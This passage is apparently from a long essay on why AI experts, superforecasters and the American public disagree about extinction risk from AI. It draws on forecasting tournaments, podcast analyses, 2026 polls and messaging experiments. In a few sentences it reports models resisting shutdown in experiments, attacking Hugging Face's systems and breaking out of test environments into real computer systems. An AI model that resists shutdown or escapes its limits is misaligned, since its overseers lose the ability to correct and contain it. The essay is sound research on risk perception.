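Field's reading test checked for ignorance more directly, by giving people new information and measuring whether their views changed. Respondents were slightly more concerned after reading one of the four passages, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They reacted much the same whether they had read Stuart Russell on alignment or a news article that didn't mention extinction. But the test was weak. Each passage took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past it, or about 22 per passage. Comparing groups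 that small would probably miss any difference below about 0.8 standard deviations.

Some respondents had clearly heard the argument before and thought it was bad. One complained that the passage had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one person named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another named the belief that people can turn it off.

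Some respondents who doubted the size of the risk still thought it deserved attention. Forty-three percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a better test of whether people disagree because they haven't heard the other side's arguments. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts) estimated risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants had months to hear the other side, and the organisers gave them a reason to listen by rewarding both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

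The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a lesser catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12 percent and 2.13 percent. Experts on other dangers also gave higher estimates than superforecasters, but the difference was largest for AI.

Neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence by the rules of probability. They think a better explanation is that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. Unlike a forecast of next year's inflation, a forecast for 2100 can't be scored for decades.

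They offer two pieces of evidence, both about the worried side. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The extreme forecasts are ambiguous, because anyone who thinks the danger begins when machines surpass people will predict little harm before then and a great deal afterwards. Misjudging other people's forecasts is clearly an error, because the organisers could compare the guesses with the real answers. It is also the mistake we would expect from people who spend most of their time with others who share their concern. But someone can make this mistake and still be right about AI.

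The lack of movement may also be reasonable. An argument should change your estimate when you first hear it, but hearing it again gives you no new evidence. Two people who already know each other's best arguments could therefore discuss them for four months and end with the same estimates.

Scott Alexander proposed almost the opposite explanation. He suspected that many participants had never been properly exposed to the case for AI risk, and that a couple of months spent discussing it alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough time to absorb it. Some experts may not have made the case well either. One participant wrote afterwards that he had forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, and that he hadn't been ready to explain why he disagreed.

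### Eighty hours of argument

The institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with a smaller, much more intensive project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. (A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.) The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

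The sceptics began by reading the case for AI risk. Over eight weeks, participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks they also held a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

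Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The median sceptic started at 0.10 percent and finished at 0.12 percent, while the median worried participant started at 25 percent and finished at 20 percent. Each median moved by a fifth of its starting value, which did little to close the 250-fold gap between them.

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

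Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so they think a lack of engagement or understanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the argument. Most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters with no obvious stake in AI, which also counts against the idea that they have a financial reason to dismiss it. Disinterested people often remained unconvinced after studying the argument for 80 hours, as we would expect if a fair reader would find it weak.

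But the sceptics had already taken part in a four-month tournament without raising their estimates above 1 percent, so the organisers had picked people who were unusually hard to persuade on this subject. The result is weak evidence of how a typical politician or engineer who has never read the argument would respond to it.

Superforecasters may also have a professional habit that misleads them here. They earned their reputations mostly on geopolitical questions that closed within two years, and in one large competition, the average question was open for 214 days. Over such a short time, betting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right. Suppose some disaster has a 0.2 percent chance of happening in any 214 days. A forecaster who rounds that down to zero will almost never be caught out. Over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, however, the same disaster would have about a 23 percent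 chance of happening. (The figures are invented, and the risk from AI is unlikely to stay constant.)

### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for what forecasters call cruxes, meaning questions that will be answered soon and whose answers would change people's estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

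Learning the answer to one of the best questions that 22 well-informed people could find would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5 percent.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative crux with an example that shows why progress is so slow. A sceptic puts the risk at 1 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of some alarming discovery by 2030. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate of the risk rises to 3.37 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, these average out to 1 percent, as they should for someone who reasons consistently. The discovery would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but still leave it far below that of someone who puts the risk at 20 percent.

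The two sides also had different concerns. The worried participants cared most about questions of alignment, such as whether research on it was succeeding, while sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. Finding out that alignment is easy would reassure someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, but it would make little difference to someone who already thought a catastrophe very unlikely for other reasons.

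The sceptics generally said that theoretical arguments didn't persuade them but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. Since then, models have resisted shutdown in experiments and attacked Hugging Face's systems. The institute could check whether the sceptics responded as they had predicted by asking the same 22 people for their estimates again.

One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. That is reasonable for each person, but a group's views can stay fixed if everyone waits for someone else to change their mind first.

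### Different pictures of the future

The two sides disagreed about the risk but made similar forecasts of what AI would be able to do. The median sceptic saw a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically important kinds of mental work, and the median worried participant saw an 88 percent chance. So the sceptics' lower level of concern didn't come from thinking powerful AI was impossible or centuries away.

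The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among worried participants and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics expected physical tasks and many uncommon, hard-to-automate jobs to keep requiring people, and they were more confident that society would respond to danger in time. They also thought that killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI.

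That last point explains only part of the gap. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic said 1 percent and the median worried participant said 32 percent. The sceptics' estimate was about eight times their final estimate for existential catastrophe, but the two groups still differed by a factor of 32.

The study also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or at least a million years with fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A permanent AI takeover of a prosperous world with eight billion people wouldn't count. One worried participant lowered their estimate because they came to think some kind of takeover was likelier than a catastrophe as the study defined it. Sceptics with tiny estimates may also have thought humans were more likely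 to lose power than to suffer such a catastrophe.

These differences arose because the two groups started from different comparisons. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which made the rapid extinction of humanity seem unlikely. Worried participants started from what happened when humans spread to new continents and many large mammals died out. Both starting points have some support in history, so more facts about language models can't easily show which is better. Worried participants were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

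The two groups' estimates were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, from 80,000 Hours, highlights this as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. That is fair, but a thousand-year forecast is so uncertain that both groups may have chosen middling numbers for that reason. The question also covered misuse and accidents, so the 30 percent isn't an estimate of the risk from misaligned AI alone.

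Some sceptics objected to being called unconcerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1 percent chance that most of humanity would die called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. People who disagree widely about the probability can therefore give the risk similar priority.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Twenty-two people are a small sample, and the debate had moderators and homework. In *Why They Disagree* (latest version September 2026), Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong studied ordinary public argument instead. They collected what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, between April 2018 and March 2026.

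Language models broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its supporting premises, then sorted the premises into facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions, and values. For example, "no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs" is a fact, "AI systems will eventually modify themselves" is a forecast, and "an AI assistant will filter out manipulative messages like spam" is a causal claim.

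The researchers found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different person gives 9,182 pairs. In 82 percent of these pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other.

The models then looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a conflict between premises that would remain even if the two people settled their other differences. About 40 percent of the roots concerned causal claims and 26 percent concerned forecasts, while only 19 percent concerned facts and 11 percent values.

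These shares need a baseline, since people may disagree often about a topic only because they discuss it often. Facts made up about 39 percent of the premises, so they would have caused about 39 percent of the disagreements if people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, but they caused only half that share. Forecasts made up only about 11 percent of the premises but caused more than a quarter of the disagreements.

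LeCun, for example, puts the risk near zero, while Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks well-behaved systems could contain the damage from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving until they modify themselves, and thinks the first serious failure could be the last.

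This supports the idea that experts have different pictures of the world, and it fits what the 22 forecasters said. It counts against the idea that sceptics care less about humanity's survival. It is weaker evidence against the idea that ignorance explains the disagreement, since two people can agree on every fact they mention even if one of them doesn't know an important argument.

The study can't rule out bias either. Koçak, Puranam and Truong stress that they analysed the reasons people gave, which may not be what led those people to their opinions. If Kunda is right, a person with a strong motive will look for a respectable claim about causes or the future, because such claims are hard to disprove. Motivated sceptics and motivated alarmists might therefore both produce this pattern.

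The method has other weaknesses. In about three-quarters of the arguments, the models had to fill in at least one premise the speaker hadn't stated. Human reviewers checked only a sample of the results. And the guests on one podcast, many of them technologists, don't represent all experts. But the method can detect disputes about values. In the podcast's arguments about AI companions, a third of all disagreements were about values, because guests argued about whether a relationship with a machine can be real.

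### Who was right about AI progress

Forecasts can at least be compared with what happens. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions, including four about how well AI would do in tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned in 2022 to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

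| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The superforecasters had expected an Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but it came in 2025.

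This is a reason to trust the experts' view of AI progress more than the superforecasters'. Suppose that in 2022 you thought each group equally likely to have the better view. The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent, so you would now be about 79 percent confident in the experts (8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3)). The other three results add less than they seem to, because all four reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models.

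However, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's full report on the scores, found that the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so the superforecasters' general belief that the world changes slowly made them more accurate about hydrogen and less accurate about AI.

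The institute also compared participants' scores on the short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Neither the worried nor the sceptical can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. But the scores covered several subjects and only a few years. Predicting when a machine will win a mathematics medal, or what hydrogen will cost, may be a different skill from predicting whether people can control a machine cleverer than they are.

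Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on tests of AI's ability to do AI research. If worry had distorted their view of AI, they should have overestimated how fast it would improve. The result suggests that their concern didn't come from overestimating what AI could do in the short term, though it doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

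The superforecasters' mistake matters less for their extinction estimates than for their confidence that society will respond in time. The sceptics in the follow-up project already expected powerful AI by 2100, so an earlier arrival can't add much to that part of their extinction estimates. But faster progress leaves fewer years for laws, tests and safety research.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he has, that would further support the experts' view of how fast AI improves, but the two sides disagree mainly about what such a system would do and whether anyone could stop it.

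## Whether the public doubts the risk or ranks it low

Most Americans tell pollsters they see a real risk that AI could destroy humanity, and some are more certain of disaster than almost any researcher. They see this risk even though most voters have presumably never heard of instrumental convergence, a term many AI researchers barely know. But very few Americans put AI among the issues that matter most to them.

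### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, so the number of readers was probably smaller.

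The next day Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Maxwell (2026) explains in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that this estimate was about future systems without proper safeguards, and that Hubinger considered the current risk low.

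This was close to a natural experiment, because a very large audience heard the warning at once from insiders. If people had doubted the danger only because nobody credible had told them about it, their opinions should have changed.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Public First poll of 2,064 American adults, conducted for Politico between 13 and 15 September. In it, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity: 17 percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 25 percent were not. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans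 worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Concern was widespread after the warnings, but the warnings may not have caused it. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and in September several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Measuring the warnings' effect also requires asking the same question before and after them. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The question isn't about extinction, but the result suggests that Coxon's posts didn't greatly change people's general opinion of AI.

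Many people also believed in the danger before September. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27 percent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

### How the wording changes the figures

Common Dreams' headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) refers to fear, but Politico's question was about risk. People can see a moderate risk of something without being afraid of it, as a homeowner might with burglary.

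Changes in the question matter more. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, "if at all", about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, or 46 percent in total. That August, WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported another YouGov survey, in which 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. The difference of about 30 points is far too large to come from sampling error or from interviewing voters in one poll and all adults in the other.

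| What pollsters asked Americans | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race? | August 2023 | 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said yes |
| Are you concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| How large is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | September 2026 | 63% at least moderate |
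| Are you concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 2023 | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Are you concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | March 2026 | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | May–June 2026 | 27% said yes |

A single group of people whose beliefs stay the same could produce most of these results. In an invented group of 100, suppose 27 people put the risk of extinction at 60 percent, 36 at 10 percent, 10 at 1 percent and 27 at zero. If a pollster asks whether extinction is likely, 27 will say yes. If the question is whether the risk is at least moderate, and 10 percent counts as moderate, 63 will say yes. If it is whether AI could possibly threaten human survival, 73 will. The group's average estimate is about 20 percent and its median is 10 percent. Many other sets of beliefs would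 fit the polls equally well, so none of the percentages in the table is an estimate of how probable the public thinks extinction is.

Answers to the question about "a technology" suggest that wording also affects how much concern people report. Since AI is a technology, anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should be at least as concerned that a technology will. But in March 2026 YouGov found 41 percent concerned about a technology, fewer than had been concerned about AI three years earlier. Other polls suggest that concern rose in between, so the figure is probably lower because the word "AI" brings films and news stories to mind and "a technology" doesn't. If so, many people form an opinion when they hear the question rather than reporting a settled one.

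The same poll offers some evidence on whether working in the industry makes people calmer. Among people who had ever worked in technology, 43 percent were concerned and 51 percent were not, compared with 41 and 45 percent of all Americans. Those who had worked in the industry were more likely to have an opinion, but about as likely to be concerned. Most technology workers don't build advanced AI, however, so this is only indirect evidence about those who do.

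Conditions in a question can also make agreement easier. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". A person who expects those safeguards to be in place can agree and still feel safe.

Policy questions have the same weakness. In Politico's poll, 48 percent chose to pause AI development and 31 percent to continue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options. In that poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Presumably, some people who chose a pause in the Politico poll would have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

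Still, these polls can't reasonably be taken to show that the public as a whole is complacent. Seventeen percent of Politico's respondents called the destruction of humanity almost certain, while at most about 5 percent of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk above 70 percent. The questions differed, and some respondents may have picked the most dramatic answer without much thought. Apocalyptic beliefs are also common in the United States, so some of the alarm about AI may come from broader pessimism. But if researchers' estimates are the benchmark, a fair number of Americans overestimate the risk.

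### Other worries about AI

When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Only 2 percent volunteered that neither would harm humanity. Those in the 52 percent may also worry about autonomous agents, since the question asked only which danger concerned them more. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent from misuse and 15 percent from misaligned AI would give the same answer as someone who puts them at 20 percent and zero.

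Many people who tell pollsters they fear AI may be thinking of terrorists using chatbots or governments using AI to watch their citizens, rather than of alignment. If so, greater public concern would increase support for controls on who can use AI, but not necessarily for research on making AI do what its developers intend.

People worry more about familiar harms than about extinction. In YouGov's March poll, 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 percent about its effect on privacy, about twice the share concerned about the end of the human race. Travis M., writing for the website Clearer Thinking, compared 16 worries about AI using data from October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the rest. Participants were mostly worried about society, and only 2.4 percent were more worried about themselves, so self-interest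 doesn't explain the order.

Concern about jobs also competes for the public's attention. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who can picture self-driving trucks running on the highway day and night and taking his job. Theusch can imagine this easily because he knows the road and the work, but a machine gradually taking control of the world's institutions is much harder to picture.

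People may be right to worry more about misinformation than about extinction, because misinformation is certain to do some harm and extinction may never happen. Showing that this ranking is a mistake would require multiplying each harm's likelihood by its severity, and YouGov's question about concern doesn't separate the two.

### Why liberals and conservatives moved apart

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by 2026. Among conservatives, the share went from 45 percent to 44 percent over the same period.

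The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. In Politico's September poll, 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters. A few days later, YouGov asked about AI's risks in general. In *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of Independents and 29 percent of Republicans called those risks very serious, the strongest description available.

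The divide also seems fairly recent. Travis M. found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern in the October 2025 data. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45 percent of Republicans.

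A Democrat was president in late 2024, and by 2026 a Republican president was dismissing warnings of extinction. Some liberals may therefore be answering partly as critics of the administration, and conservatives partly as its supporters. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in October 2026, and people who disapprove can also show it in how they answer a question about the end of humanity.

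But the two groups could also disagree because they trust different sources, without either one reasoning badly or in bad faith. If you trust the president and he says that a slowdown would hand the lead to China, you have some reason to doubt the people who want one. If you trust the scientists who warn about AI more than you trust him, you have a reason to worry.

Universal habits of mind, such as avoiding thoughts of death or misjudging exponential growth, should affect liberals and conservatives about equally. They might keep everyone's concern lower than it should be, but they can't explain why concern rose 19 points in one group and stayed flat in the other. Explaining that difference requires looking at what each group heard and whom it believed.

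### Distrust of the people giving the warnings

Many of the best-known warnings come from companies that most Americans distrust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 percent had no trust in the leaders of AI companies and another 29 percent had not much, while only 3 percent had a lot. Distrust was already common in 2023, when 82 percent of voters in a YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

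People who distrust an AI company may dismiss its warnings of extinction as a trick to make its product sound powerful. Others who distrust it may take the danger seriously and conclude that the company shouldn't be in charge of managing it.

The second reaction seems more common. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. If Quinnipiac's and Politico's figures both hold for the same public, at least about 24 percent of Americans distrust AI leaders but think they mean what they say (74 + 50 − 100). In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, roughly what one would expect from people who believe the warning but don't trust the person giving it.

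Distrust may also help explain why more people fear misuse than autonomous machines. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent thought AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. But 71 percent thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so many people must see both good and bad motives.

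Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic by leaving, which makes his own warning hard to explain as marketing for the company. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he believed what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right, because someone can give up a lot for a mistaken belief.

### Believing in extinction and ranking AI low

The best evidence on how the public ranks AI comes from The Argument's poll, in which voters named their two most important issues. Only 6 percent included AI. A quarter of all voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI but did not put AI in their top two.

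Since 27 percent expected extinction, only about 2 percent of voters can have both expected it and ranked AI in their top two issues. That is about one in 14 of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 of the other voters. The poll's figures are rounded, so the real rates could easily be equal. People who thought AI would probably destroy humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue.

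The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, since AI could be every voter's third most important issue and still be in nobody's top two. Voters who did choose AI may also have been thinking about jobs or data centres. But one might expect a person who thinks AI will cause human extinction to put it in the top two.

This comparison doesn't require knowing the true risk, because it is between people's priorities and their own beliefs. A voter who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent may be consistent in worrying more about rent, but the same priority needs explaining in a voter who thinks extinction is likely.

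The voter may expect extinction to come centuries from now, or may think that no politician can prevent it. The answer may also have been a guess that the voter wouldn't bet money on. Another possible explanation is scope neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to the size of a harm. Only scope neglect is clearly an error in valuing a risk that the voter believes in.

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States. Ending it was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened in 2022. He also notes that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already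 most exposed to AI.

If Jain is right, the public should give an AI risk higher priority once the harm is visible. That may be soon enough for unemployment, because voters can react to the first wave of job losses and prevent a larger one. For loss of control, it would be soon enough only if the early incidents were noticeable and survivable. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would raise the issue's priority with the public. The break-outs in the summer of 2026 and Coxon's resignation came after the poll, so repeating the question would show whether events of that size are enough.

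Climate change offers a partial comparison. When Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, more than half said that climate change made them think humanity was doomed. Yet Green parties lost seats in the 2024 European Parliament election. The two groups overlap only partly, because most European voters are older than the people Hickman surveyed and many of those young people lived outside Europe. Still, the results suggest that people can believe climate change will be catastrophic, as some believe of AI, and vote much as they otherwise would.

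Other questions make AI look like a much higher priority. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most did about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Respondents didn't have to choose between these goals, but the results are still informative because people didn't rate every goal this highly. Only about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

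### Votes and daily habits

Telling a pollster that you support a pause takes little effort, so the gap between concern and action has to be judged by what people do. But even someone very worried about AI may have few useful ways to act.

If two candidates have equally vague positions on AI but very different plans for housing, even a voter who cares far more about AI should choose based on housing, because the vote can't change anything about AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, so many voters may be in roughly this position. Data centres became prominent in several major races before the November midterms, but someone who votes against a data centre may be thinking about electricity bills.

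Worried people also keep using AI. Rutgers found that half of Americans were worried about the technology in August 2026, as were 48 percent of daily users. Using AI can be consistent with worrying about it, because one person who cancels a subscription makes almost no difference to how fast companies develop AI and may find work harder.

People's feelings may predict their future actions better than their current habits do. Rutgers found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Angry people are often more willing to protest than worried ones, although the anger could be about jobs, schools or AI companies' behaviour rather than extinction.

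Researchers could measure action more directly by giving each participant $10 to keep or divide between an AI safety organisation, a food bank and a climate charity. If people who expected extinction gave no more to AI safety than people who didn't, that would be stronger evidence than any poll result that their stated belief has little influence on what they do. Some might still give nothing to AI safety because they doubt that the organisation could help, though.

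### Experiments with messages

The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans by asking them to choose the best and worst from a selection. Of the six themes, existential risk did worst.

Tests of this kind are good at revealing preferences because respondents can't rate everything highly. A message gains a point when someone picks it as the best and loses one when someone picks it as the worst. But the scores are relative, so some messages would beat others even if a respondent found all 18 convincing or all 18 absurd. The result is therefore evidence that extinction is a less appealing subject than the others, not that people disbelieve it. This fits The Argument's finding that people can believe in the danger and still care more about other things. The Seismic Foundation presumably wanted its warnings about existential risk to do well, so the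 result deserves more trust than if they had come first.

The research firm Engagious (2026) found in August that a message can fail because it doesn't match people's own experience. The claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber. The researchers replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better with both liberals and conservatives. Both groups were also receptive to specific rules. Conservatives preferred these to the general idea of "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

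A longer argument may do more than a slogan. In Kestin and Soares's study of the Harvard talk, listeners' average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent. But they were already far more worried than most AI researchers. Nearly all the listeners also already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, so the talk had almost no room to increase that agreement.

The study also had no control group. Some people might have raised their estimates after an hour of thinking about the subject, whatever the speaker said. If the organisers had asked a random half of the audience to take the second survey just before the talk, they could have separated the effect of the talk from the effect of answering the questions twice.

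Larger experiments have tested whether extinction warnings reduce people's other concerns. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risk raised readers' concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In every condition, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

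This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. It is less useful for judging priority, because Hoes and Gilardi's participants could be more concerned about everything at once, while parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Coverage of bias could shrink even if readers stayed just as worried about it.

Hou and colleagues' test of openly alarming articles was smaller than Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, so it could easily have missed an effect on fear of catastrophe like the one Hoes and Gilardi found. Neither experiment checked whether reading the warnings changed how people later voted, donated or otherwise acted.

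### Which gap the public shows

There is little sign that the public generally doubts the risk. A quarter of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were not concerned about AI threatening human survival, and some of them may underestimate the risk. But the majority see a danger that many experts also see, and a substantial minority rate it higher than most experts do. Disbelief mostly does not explain public inaction in the United States. These polls do not show whether the same is true in countries where AI companies and their critics get less attention.

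The gap in priority is real for many of the voters who call extinction likely but leave AI out of their top two issues. For voters who think extinction is only possible, the polls aren't enough to tell whether a low ranking is a mistake, since that depends on how likely they think extinction is and what they believe a government could do about it. The gap in action is the least certain, because people who rank AI low would be expected to do little about it, and those who rank it high have had few chances to vote on it.

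Normalcy bias is therefore a poor explanation for the public's behaviour, since it should make people disbelieve the warnings, and most don't. Scope neglect, psychological distance and the belief that nothing can be done all fit better. Pollsters could compare these explanations by asking voters who expect extinction why they left AI out of their top two issues. If most answered that no politician could prevent extinction, scarier warnings would probably make little difference, and campaigners would do better to explain which laws might work.

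## Why politicians may hold back

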